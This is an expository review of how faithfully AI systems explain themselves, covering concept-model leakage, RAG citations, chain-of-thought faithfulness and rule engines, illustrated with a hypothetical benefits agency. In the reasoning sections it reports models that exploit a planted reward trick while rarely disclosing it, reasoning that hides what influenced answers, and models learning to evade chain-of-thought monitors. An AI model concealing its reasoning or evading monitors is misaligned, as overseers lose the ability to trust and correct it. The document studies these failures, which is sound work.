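I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true state of the concept, Ĉ is the model's score for it, and Y is the correct outcome. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In the example, the fluid score is more informative about who needs intensive care than fluid itself is, because the score also reflects which machine took the picture.

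Leakage also makes corrections unreliable, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). If a doctor confirms that Ben has fluid by setting his score to 1, the recommendation changes to intensive care because the model associates that score with the portable machine, even though she has added no new information about his lungs.

Leakage depends partly on how developers train the model. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to "soft" scores, such as 0.95, which can carry extra information. If developers train both steps together, g can learn to put hints in the decimals and f can learn to use them. Developers can avoid this by training f separately on the true yes-or-no labels. Rounding the scores would also remove the hint in the example, since Anna and Ben would both get a "yes". But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based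 Methods* (2025) reports that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. For example, a model might wrongly answer "no" mainly for patients who turn out not to need intensive care.

Some later designs have made leakage worse. Concept embedding models give each concept a richer description than a single score to improve accuracy, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this tends to increase leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in a small test with one training run per design, where an ordinary concept bottleneck model had a leakage score of 0.052 and a concept embedding model had 0.098. A design called ECBM had only 0.002, but it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts, so a doctor who read the concepts would learn little about why it made its prediction. Somebody who buys a model for its low leakage score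 should therefore also change a few concepts and check that the prediction changes.

Designers have reason to let extra information through, because a short list of concepts may leave out something that matters. Several models deliberately include a route around the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that closing it can make predictions substantially worse. In the X-ray example, the hospital could add "portable machine" as a separate concept, which doctors could then see and object to.

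The benefit agency's extraction step could leak too. The language model reads all 180 pages before it reports a walking distance, so it might tend to report the longer distance for claimants whose files look weak for other reasons. Anyone could still read the points table, but the entry labelled "walking distance" would partly reflect how strong the whole claim looks. To test for this, the agency could give the model the physiotherapist's letter alone, then add pages that have nothing to do with walking, and see whether the reported distance changes.

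## Do cited sources, plans and written reasoning show what an answer rests on?

The trace of the benefit agency's extraction step shows only that 180 pages went in and "200 metres" came out. Many systems add a citation, a plan or a paragraph of reasoning, which looks more informative. But the language model generates these too, so somebody still has to check whether they describe how it reached its answer.

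### Three claims about a trace

Suppose the applicant's trace contains the entry "Walking distance: 200 metres. Source: physiotherapist's letter." Anyone who relies on this entry may be making up to three assumptions, and each needs its own check.

| Claim | What it means here | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The trace is complete | It contains all the text the model received and returned | Compare the log with the program that calls the model |
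| Its statements are true | The letter gives 200 metres as her walking distance | Read the letter |
| What it records caused the output | The model reported 200 metres because of the letter | Change the letter, rerun the model and see whether the distance changes |

Her trace might be complete, but the statement is misleading because the letter gives 200 metres only for a good day. The model may have taken the figure from an old form elsewhere in the file rather than from the letter. If so, she could send in a clearer letter from the physiotherapist and get the same result.

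Completeness is the easiest of these to guarantee, since ordinary code can save the exact text it sends to the model. But you can't tell from this record of the input which of the 180 pages affected the answer.

### Giving a model documents to work from

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. It often chooses passages by converting the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and picking the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model can then draw on those passages as well as on what it learned in training. The bank's memory lookup works roughly like this, and the model needs it because the decorator's letter from March was not in its training text.

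Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted RAG as a way to stop invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools on 202 legal questions registered in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement, or if it was correct but "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it.

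Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4 without any documents hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions.

Many of the wrong answers linked to real cases. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment that had struck it down. Westlaw reported the US Supreme Court as holding the opposite of what it decided in Robers v. United States. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed both errors.

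Westlaw also repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statements first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case marked as bad law. If so, the tool left out citations for the statements that most needed checking.

The tests ran between March and May 2024 and, according to LLRX (2026), appear to cover older versions of the products, so the percentages may be out of date.

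### Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can support a statement even if the model didn't rely on it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a passage that mentions it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They count a citation as faithful only if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it.

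Researchers tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The phrase adds no evidence there, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026). In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. They then added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. The table compares the two studies on questions from the same dataset, Natural Questions.

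| Passage that received the words | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% | 14.0% |
| Already cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |
| Unrelated to the question | 12% | 10.8% |

Khan and Bhuyan criticise the earlier study for not checking how often a model would cite the passage without the added words. For the first row, though, removing those words restores the original prompt, and the model did not cite the passage in response to that prompt. The rate without the added words is therefore zero, so the missing check can't explain the gap between 57% and 14%.

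Another difference is that Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared, which happened in 63% to 70% of cases. Even if none of the excluded answers cited the altered passage, the rate over all answers would be at least 0.63 × 57%, or about 36%. A likelier explanation is that Command R+ could attach several citations to one phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one per sentence. Qwen therefore had to drop the correct citation to cite the altered passage, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

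The 57% is therefore the rate at which one model cited a passage altered to trap it, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract suggests the latter. Rates also vary with the material. On a set of questions about web pages, Khan and Bhuyan's model cited the altered passage only 2.9% of the time. They also acknowledge a more charitable reading, because they had told the model to answer from the passages, and after the change the cited passage did contain the words.

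Rewarding a model for correct answers, whether or not its citations are right, doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained this way from the same Qwen model. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The samples were large enough that Khan and Bhuyan would probably have noticed a change of seven percentage points.

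### Answers from memory

The planted words show that a model can cite the wrong passage, but they don't show where its answer came from. The Qwen model might have used the Heath Ledger article and then cited the cartoon. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where the answer came from. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. If the model gives the false number, it is using the passages, and if it repeats the original, it is relying on its training.

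Five Qwen models of different sizes relied on their training, rather than the passages, for 1.2% (the smallest model) to 13.3% (the largest) of the claims that the test could classify. A mid-sized Llama model did so for 15.7%. The four models above 1.5 billion parameters gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training, about as often as for claims that came from the passages.

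The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. For the largest Qwen model, the rate rose from 8.5% when the date was moved by two to five years to 17.6% when it was moved by more than a century. Ignoring a date that is off by 150 years might be sensible, as long as the model doesn't cite the passage as the source for a different date. In about a quarter of its answers, the same model gave the false date but objected that the source looked wrong and gave the true date as well, which is probably the most useful response for a reader.

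These models still relied mainly on the passages. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could supply 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those values. So an auditor who knows that a model has learned a fact can't conclude that it answered from memory.

Companies often check citations with a second model that estimates whether a passage supports a statement. In this experiment, such a checker was no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues had removed the original date from every passage, so the passages cited for these answers contradicted them, and the checker failed to detect the contradiction. They attribute this failure to a model answering from memory choosing a citation that agrees with its answer, which may well happen in ordinary use but doesn't explain this result.

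A few lines of code that checked whether the cited passage contained the date would have done much better. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this check would have flagged all 35 answers from memory and only 3.5% of the cited answers that came from the passages. But it would have worked only because the researchers had changed the passages. When a passage agrees with what the model learned in training, the citation supports the answer either way, so comparing the texts can't show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

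An auditor who runs this kind of test has to change every copy of the fact. In a 180-page medical file, a walking distance might appear in a dozen places. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The unchanged titles roughly doubled the measured rates.

The experiments cover fairly small models, so larger commercial ones might behave differently. The results agree with *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026), which examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B to find what determines whether it adds a citation. It found that the model relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appeared in the passage and the answer.

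A model's memory is less likely to cause errors about personal facts than about rules. The model is unlikely to have learned anything about the decorator's car loan in training. But if the legislature changed the points table last year, the model might apply the old threshold from its training data while citing the new regulation. An applicant could spot the mistake by looking up the regulation, provided the letter stated the threshold the agency had used.

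### Written reasoning and hidden hints

A chain of thought is text in which a language model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect what the model writes next. Developers have trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought, usually by rewarding them for correct final answers. A chain of thought can leave out things that affected the answer, and the answer doesn't have to depend on the steps it includes, even though the text reads like an explanation.

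Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed the first of these problems in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 tasks and tried to push them towards particular answers. In one version, the prompt began with several worked examples in which the correct option was always A, and the models then tended to choose A. In another, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned what had influenced them.

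Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. If the hint changed the model's answer to A, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model on tasks where it could earn a reward by choosing a planted wrong answer. It learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the trick in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought.

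Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found a higher rate: DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training may have greatly improved disclosure, but the rate for the same model was 39% in one study and 59% in the other. The result depends heavily on the test, so neither study's figures can be applied to a benefit system.

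The agency could run its own version by adding a note to old files saying that a previous assessor had recommended refusal. It could then find the cases in which the note changed the result and count how often the reasoning mentioned the note. The count would show how well the reasoning discloses this one influence, but not whether it leaves out others that nobody thought to test.

Hint experiments give good evidence about cause because the researchers add the hint themselves and see the answer change. They don't show whether the steps the model did write affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes other research that tests this directly by cutting a chain of thought short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, and then checking whether the answer changes. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the model and the task. The paper also reviews work which found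 that written reasoning is often unfaithful on ordinary questions without planted hints.

### Changing an agent's first step

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, inserts mistakes into the reasoning of an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent first answers a question and writes out its steps. The procedure then replaces the first step with one that contradicts it, and the agent continues from there, writing new later steps and a new answer. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rates the similarity of the two answers between 0 and 1:

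faithfulness score = 1 − similarity of the two answers

If the answers are nearly the same although the change to the first step was substantial, Khanzadeh counts a violation.

| Subject | Average score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

The size of the experiment is unclear. Khanzadeh describes a dataset of 500 questions but later refers to an audit of 30 traces, 76.7% of which had violations. The percentages in the table can't all come from those 30 traces, because a rate of 96% is possible only with at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% only with at least 12 more, which makes 35.

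Khanzadeh concludes that the agent's reasoning is "Reasoning Theater", and that its answers come from what the model learned in training. In one case, the first step was changed to deny that humans cause global warming, and the agent still gave almost the same answer as before (similarity 0.97). But a person who found that sentence in their notes would also correct it and reach much the same answer.

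A trace can still be faithful when the agent corrects a false statement in it. Khanzadeh accepts that the agent often notices the contradiction in a later step and returns to its original answer, but calls this catastrophic for faithfulness. If the agent writes "the previous statement is wrong, because human emissions cause most of the warming" and answers accordingly, the new trace accurately describes how it reached its answer. The trace would be unfaithful if the later steps all accepted the false premise and the answer contradicted them. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, and an agent could get a perfect score by believing every false statement in its trace.

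A tester could tell many of these cases apart by reading the new steps. She could also change facts that the model can't correct. In the loan example, she could replace the $350 car payment with $0 in the agent's reasoning and remove the credit report from its input. Without that payment, the decorator qualifies for the loan. If the agent still refused the decorator and no other step gave a reason, the calculation in its reasoning probably didn't decide the case.

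The lower violation rate for mathematics fits the idea that agents depend on their written steps when they can't recall the answer. The scoring method may also contribute, because different numerical answers are easy to tell apart, while two long answers about the climate can differ on an important point and still share most of their content.

### Agents that audit themselves

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a method for having agents check their reasoning before they act on it. A model writes four versions of its reasoning under different instructions, for example to start from the evidence or from its assumptions. The method selects two versions that differ in structure, and an auditor, also run on a language model, searches them for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions, contradictions and circular reasoning. For each fault, the auditor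 identifies the step and specifies what would count as a repair. The model rewrites only that step, and the audit starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In one example, the agent had to find an arena's seating capacity. In one version of its reasoning, it guessed 3,700 from a range of 3,500 to 4,000. The auditor flagged the guess as unjustified, and the agent replaced it with a figure from a document it could cite.

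The table shows results for a small Llama model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

| | Plain chain of thought | SAVER | SAVER without the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps flagged as unsupported | 27.4% | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Traces with no faults found | 24.9% | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| Exactly correct answers | 38.3% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

SAVER left far fewer faults in the reasoning, as measured by its own audit. Yuan and colleagues used the same audit procedure to repair the traces and to score them, so any fault the audit tends to miss would be neither repaired nor counted. Ratings from human readers who hadn't seen the audit would be stronger evidence.

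The audit had almost no effect on accuracy, so the agent's gain over plain chain of thought must come from other parts of the method, such as writing several versions. Yuan and colleagues call a step faithful if the available evidence supports it, but such support doesn't establish that the step caused the answer. If a model guesses correctly and then repairs its reasoning until every step has a source, the final trace justifies the answer better but describes less accurately how the model found it.

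An applicant may still prefer the better argument, because she can check each source and object to any that are wrong. But an auditor who wants to know why the system makes a certain kind of mistake needs the original reasoning, so the agency should keep the drafts as well.

### When the written steps do the work

Korbak and colleagues (2025) defend the use of written reasoning, or chain of thought, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces. If a task needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to store intermediate results in its chain of thought. They argue that on such tasks, at least some of the important reasoning must therefore appear in the text.

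Hint experiments mostly use hints that a model can follow without working anything out. If a prompt says that a professor recommends A, the model can choose A without mentioning the professor in its chain of thought. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested whether this explains why models leave hints out. The researchers used hints that took work to decode. When a hint was too complicated to use without written steps, the chain of thought nearly always showed the model working it out.

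In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes it. They gave models forbidden tasks hard enough to require written steps, and a monitor read the chain of thought. The models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with considerable help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

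These results concern monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect something important, such as a mistake or misconduct, from the reasoning. An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for this. If the one in the benefit case contains the sentence "I will use the distance on a good day", a caseworker can catch the error at once, whatever else the model left out. But a chain of thought with no visible error doesn't show that the model made none. *Lie to Me* cites work in which models looked faithful but were still hard to monitor because they omitted key factors, and monitorability varied sharply between model families.

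Korbak and colleagues also warn that monitorability is fragile, because developers might train models to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, or build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitorability had decreased in its model GPT-6 Astra. An agency therefore can't assume that test results from last year's model still apply after an upgrade.

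The argument also applies to only part of the benefit system. A model might need written steps to decide among dozens of conflicting medical reports, but it can extract a distance from a letter without writing any reasoning. Any reasons it gives for "200 metres" could therefore be rationalisation. The agency would learn more about the extraction step by changing the letter and running the model again.

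## What changes when explicit rules decide and a language model only reads and writes?

An agency that can't rely on a language model's account of its own reasoning can keep the model out of the decision. In this design, a language model extracts facts from the file, an engine that people can inspect applies the rules to those facts, and a language model puts the result into words. The invented benefit system works this way, with the points table as its engine.

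The engine can be a points table, a program that reasons from logical rules, a set of checkers that accept or reject the model's proposals, or a Bayesian network that weighs uncertain facts.

### Logical rules

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and two older models translate questions into formal logic. A translation might contain the facts that a circuit is complete and has a light bulb, and the rule that a bulb in a complete circuit glows. A solver, an ordinary program that applies fixed inference steps, then derives the answer. Finally, either a few simple rules or a language model turns the answer back into English.

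The table shows how GPT-4's translations did on three sets of questions. The last column is the product of the other two and gives the share of all questions that the solver answered correctly.

| Questions | Translations the solver could run | Correct answers among those | Correct through the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting objects in order | 100% | 87.6% | 88% |
| Logic problems written by experts | 79.9% | 80.4% | 64% |
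| Law school entrance test | 32.6% | 60.0% | 20% |

When a translation would not run, Logic-LM gave GPT-4's own step-by-step answer instead. About two-thirds of its answers to the law school questions therefore did not go through the solver. A benefit agency with a fallback like this would have to mark in the trace which cases used it, or applicants would think that rules had decided their claims when a language model had.

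Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to GPT-4 to repair its translations. After that, 85.8% of the expert-written problems ran, but the share of these that were answered correctly stayed at about 80%. Error messages can help GPT-4 fix a misplaced symbol, but the solver reports no error when GPT-4 misunderstands a sentence and still writes valid logic. In one such case, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote "Dan > Eve", which reversed the order.

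The solver's steps are faithful whether or not the translation is correct, because they produced the answer. Pan and colleagues promise faithful reasoning only when the translation is correct, but if it is wrong, the trace still accurately describes a valid deduction from a false premise.

### Checking a plan that the model proposes

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) give the language model a larger role in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The model proposes a complete plan, and critics examine it. Hard critics, which are usually ordinary programs, test whether the plan is correct. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess qualities such as style. The system sends any problems they find back to the model, which tries again until the plan passes every hard critic's test or the attempts run out.

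Kambhampati and colleagues want the hard critics to be separate programs because they think language models can't check their own plans. When they asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points matched, it was no better at recognising a correct colouring than at producing one. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected some that were right. Their claim looks too broad given how much GPT-4's own checks improved the puzzle planner MAP, but only a sound external checker can guarantee anything about the plans that pass.

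Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, giving GPT-4o up to ten attempts. Its success rate rose from 56.1% to 83.3% at finding meeting times and from 3.4% to 40.0% at planning trips between cities. Newer models would probably start from a higher rate.

According to the paper's abstract, every plan the system returns is "guaranteed correct", but the guarantee covers only what the critics test. One task was to meet as many friends as possible in a day. The critics checked only the plan's format and whether each meeting was feasible, so a feasible plan to meet just one friend would have passed.

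A benefit agency could use this design for its planning module. The language model would propose which medical reports to request, and code would check that the plan covers every disputed activity and meets the legal deadline. If no plan passed after ten attempts, a caseworker would take over. The code relies on the model's reading of the file, so it would still miss any disputed activity that the model had not listed.

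### Glassbox and a claim for benefits

Both of these engines treat each fact as either true or false. The Glassbox Framework, which Leonelli proposed in June 2026, uses a Bayesian network to allow for doubt about what the language model read. Legal and other experts choose the network's variables, the links between them and the starting probabilities before the system handles any claims.

In Leonelli's example, eligibility depends on four conditions: employment status, income, residency and contribution record. The network also links employment to income, since people without jobs are less likely to have a regular income. A language model reads an applicant's file and reports with high confidence that he is unemployed. It also finds weak signs that he has a regular income. The network gives this combination a low probability, so the system asks the model a second, narrower question about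 income alone, directing it to evidence such as bank statements, employer references and freelance contracts. This time, the model reports no income. The final trace looks like this:

| Variable | What the model reported | What the network did | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Unemployed, high confidence | Found it consistent | 0.91 |
| Income, first reading | Unclear, low confidence | Flagged a conflict | – |
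| Income, second reading | Not received | Found it consistent | 0.83 |
| Residency | Confirmed resident | Found it consistent | 0.97 |
| Contributions | 18 months confirmed | Found it consistent | 0.88 |
| Eligibility | – | Inferred it from the rest | 0.87 |

Glassbox is a conceptual proposal that Leonelli has not built or tested, and its probabilities are only illustrations. If the law required all four conditions, the applicant's probability of qualifying could be no higher than the probability of meeting the least certain condition, which is 0.83. The trace's final figure of 0.87 makes sense only if some people can qualify without meeting every condition, for instance because the law allows a small income. An applicant who received this trace would need to know whether the law requires all four conditions or allows exceptions.

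The conflict check would catch only misreadings that clash with other facts. If the model missed a folder of freelance invoices, it might report "unemployed" and "no income", which are consistent with each other, so the system would not query it again. The check could also flag correct readings. Someone who has lost her job but receives rent from a lodger has an unusual but true combination of facts, and a second query might lead the model to replace a correct reading with one that fits the network better. Leonelli accepts that nobody has yet worked out when the system should stop querying, and treats a conflict it can't resolve as useful information in itself.

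### The right calculation with the wrong ratio

Leonelli advises against entering the model's readings as certain facts, because the network would then inherit every misreading. Each reading should instead shift a probability by an amount that depends on how reliable it is. The measure of reliability is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of this reading if it is true ÷ chance of this reading if it is false

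The network multiplies its starting odds by this ratio. Suppose 70% of claimants have no income, which gives starting odds of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.33. The model reads "no income", and the agency assumes that this reading is nine times as likely when the claimant has no income as when the claimant has some. The new odds are 2.33 × 9 = 21, which is a probability of 21 ÷ 22, or about 0.95.

Now suppose this claimant's file consists of bank statements showing irregular payments from customers. The model often outputs "no income" for such files because it finds no payslips, so the true ratio is only 1.5. The odds should be 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, and the probability 3.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.78.

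If the other conditions are settled and the agency automatically approves claims above 0.90, the assumed ratio leads to approval, while the true ratio would have sent the file to a caseworker. The table shows the difference for 1,000 claimants with files like this one, 700 of whom have no income, assuming the model reads 90% of those 700 files correctly.

| | Ratio of 9 | Ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
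| Claimants without income whom the model reads as "no income" | 630 | 630 |
| Claimants with income whom the model reads as "no income" | 30 | 180 |
| Share of "no income" readings that are right | 95% | 78% |

The agency would expect to approve 30 people wrongly but would approve 180, and it might later demand the money back from them. Yet each trace would look sound. It would show a starting probability of 0.70, a reading of "no income", a ratio of 9 and a result of 0.95, and anyone who repeated the calculation would get the same answer. An auditor could find the fault only by comparing the model's readings with files whose true contents are known.

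She would need a fair number of them for each kind of document. From this starting point, the probability exceeds 0.90 only if the ratio is above about 3.9. Suppose she finds 20 files of this type from people who did have income, and the model misreads two of them. That 10% error rate matches the assumed ratio of 9. But with so few files, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 30%, which would give a ratio of 3 and a probability of about 0.87.

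A second reading can also create false confidence. If the system asked the same model about the same bank statements again and counted the answer as new evidence with a ratio of 9, the probability would rise from 0.95 to more than 0.99. But if the model misread the statements the first time, it would probably make the same mistake again.

Leonelli describes obtaining valid ratios from a language model as an open problem. The model assigns probabilities to the next fragment of text, not to whether a claimant has an income, so the agency can't just copy them into the network.

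### How often do models misread the facts?

Some of the best measurements come from US tax law. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses invented cases about nine sections of the tax code, which researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. People had already translated the statutes and cases into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The Prolog solver gets every case right with these human translations, so when a language model translates the facts instead, its errors show up as wrong or missing answers. The table gives results for 100 cases in which the system had to calculate the tax to the nearest dollar.

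| Set-up | GPT-4.1: right / wrong / no answer | GPT-5: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model calculates the tax itself | 48 / 52 / 0 | 76 / 24 / 0 |
| The model translates both statutes and facts | 39 / 31 / 30 | 53 / 13 / 34 |
| People translated the statutes; the model translates the facts | 87 / 8 / 5 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| The same, but two attempts must agree | 81 / 5 / 14 | 84 / 6 / 10 |

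Both models did much better when people had written the rules. In those set-ups the model also saw five similar cases with correct translations, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but an agency could provide such examples too. Asking for two matching answers removed only about a third of the errors, since a model often misreads a case the same way twice.

The number of errors is a poor guide to how much they cost. Jurayj and colleagues estimated what each error would cost in overpaid tax or legal penalties, and counted $270 for each case that the system left to a professional. Based on their averages, GPT-4.1's eight errors in the third set-up would cost about $23,400 in total, while GPT-5's nine would cost about $230. A few very large mistakes could explain most of this gap, so a benefit agency should record the size of the payment error each misreading causes as well as how often misreadings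 happen.

In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with newer models. They also changed the figures in the rules and the cases to see whether the models had memorised the published answers. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy.

| Questions | Model answers alone | Model translates, solver answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a calculation | 99% | 98% |
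| The same, with new figures | 75% | 98% |
| Amount of tax owed | 81% | 88% |
| The same, with new figures | 73% | 81% |
| Yes or no, about concepts such as "dependent" | 92% | 80% |

The solver's advantage on new figures matters to an agency because legislatures often change thresholds, and staff can update a rule by editing a number. Memorised answers may explain much of Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 99% to 75%, since a separate test suggested that it had seen most of the original cases in training. But the new false statements were only about 1 to 5% off the right amount, so some of the drop may come from harder arithmetic.

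The bottom row is the most worrying for benefit claims, because benefit law also depends heavily on concepts such as who counts as a dependant. Even with correct rules and a reliable solver, the system got one in five of that row's questions wrong, because the model mistranslated the case or the question. The other eleven models did about as badly, answering 76% to 81% correctly. The agency's medical files are much messier than invented tax cases, so a rate measured on the tax cases can't be used as an estimate for the files.

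Measurements from working offices are harder to interpret. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 checks from 200 applications and found that on average 76% needed no human review. That figure includes results with obvious errors, such as a misplaced digit, so it is not an accuracy rate, and someone still has to look at a result to notice such an error.

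The system in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) reads documents for the German central bank. It tends to send ambiguous documents to staff, so it rarely accepts an ineligible security but holds back some eligible ones. The bank can probably tolerate the delay. But a month's wait for a caseworker can harm a benefit claimant who has no other income, so a benefits agency that also sent ambiguous cases to staff would need enough caseworkers to review them quickly.

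Agencies may want language models to write the rules as well, since translating a statute by hand takes expert time. *SAGE* (2026) reports that its system extracted 3,896 rules from 115 company guidelines, with a hallucination rate of 3.2% and coverage of 82.6%. The system sent 28.6% of the rules to human reviewers. These figures come from the paper's evaluation of its own system, and company guidelines are not statutes. For an agency, the incomplete coverage would be more dangerous than the hallucinations, because a reviewer can check an invented rule against its supposed source, but a missing exemption doesn't appear in the trace at all.

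### A letter that misstates the decision

The model can also introduce an error when it writes the letter after the engine has decided. Suppose the engine correctly gives an applicant 4 points for walking and 2 for washing under the points table, and refuses her claim. The model might write that she received no points for washing, or that she can send more evidence within 60 days when the law allows 30. The decision and the trace would both be right, but she might waste her appeal on a ground the agency never used, or miss the deadline. The letters for the US Department of Veterans Affairs' automated grants often had similar faults.

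The experiments above don't measure this kind of error. The tax studies scored the solver's answer, and Logic-LM's questions were multiple choice. Pan and colleagues did find that some results are harder to put into words than others. Fixed rules can turn a solver's output into "true", but turning a list of numbered positions into "the convertible is the oldest" required a more flexible method. Glassbox also relies on a language model for its final text.

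For a points table, the agency hardly needs a language model to write the letter. Ordinary code can fill a template with each fact, its source, the points it earned and the total required. If the agency still wants a model to write it, code can compare every number and date in the letter with the engine's output and stop the letter if any differ. This check would miss a sentence that gives the right numbers but the wrong reason. A second model could extract the stated reasons for comparison with the trace, but that would add another extraction step with its own errors.

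An accurate template can still be hard to read. Participants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) described decision letters full of bureaucratic language and benefit calculations that they could not verify or challenge. They hoped that language models would explain decisions in terms of their own circumstances. An agency could send a model's plain-language summary with the template, as long as the agency states which text applies if the two conflict. A summary that gives the wrong reason would not meet the European duty to explain the procedure actually applied.

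### An orderly trace of a wrong rule

Leonelli warns that a badly designed network can produce traces that are coherent but legally wrong, and that officials may trust them more than a language model's unexplained answer. A points table can mislead in the same way. If the statute means the distance a person can walk repeatedly but the table uses the distance she can walk once, every refusal will come with a clear calculation that applies the wrong test, and a tribunal that checks the arithmetic may think it has checked the decision. Learning the rules from past decisions wouldn't solve this, because the network would reproduce the agency's earlier practices, including any unlawful ones.

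But people can test explicit rules far more thoroughly than they can test a language model. Suppose walking and washing were the only activities in the table, and people who can walk more than 200 metres got no points for it. There would be six possible cases:

| | Needs no help to wash | Needs help to wash |
|---|---|---|
| Walks less than 50 metres | 10, award | 12, award |
| Walks 50 to 200 metres | 4, refuse | 6, refuse |
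| Walks more than 200 metres | 0, refuse | 2, refuse |

Needing help with washing is in the points table but never changes the result. The legislature presumably included it for a reason, so someone should check whether the agency copied the points or the threshold wrongly. A table with 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million possible cases. A computer can run them all to find oddities, such as a condition that never matters or a more severe disability that earns fewer points, but people still have to decide whether each oddity is a mistake.

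A program can also guarantee that it applies an exemption. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) presents an eligibility module that treats each legal route to a benefit as a separate branch, so someone who is exempt on medical grounds always qualifies through the medical branch, even if they fail the usual test. A language model that reads the same rules might let the failed test outweigh the exemption. The paper limits its guarantee to the formula as written, and the solver can't check whether that formula matches the legislation.

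Explicit rules are also easier to challenge one at a time. A claimant's lawyer can argue that the 50-metre rule is based on a wrong reading of the statute without disputing anything else in the system. If she wins, the agency changes that one rule and can search its records for everyone the old version affected. When a language model makes the whole decision, the agency has no equivalent rule to change.

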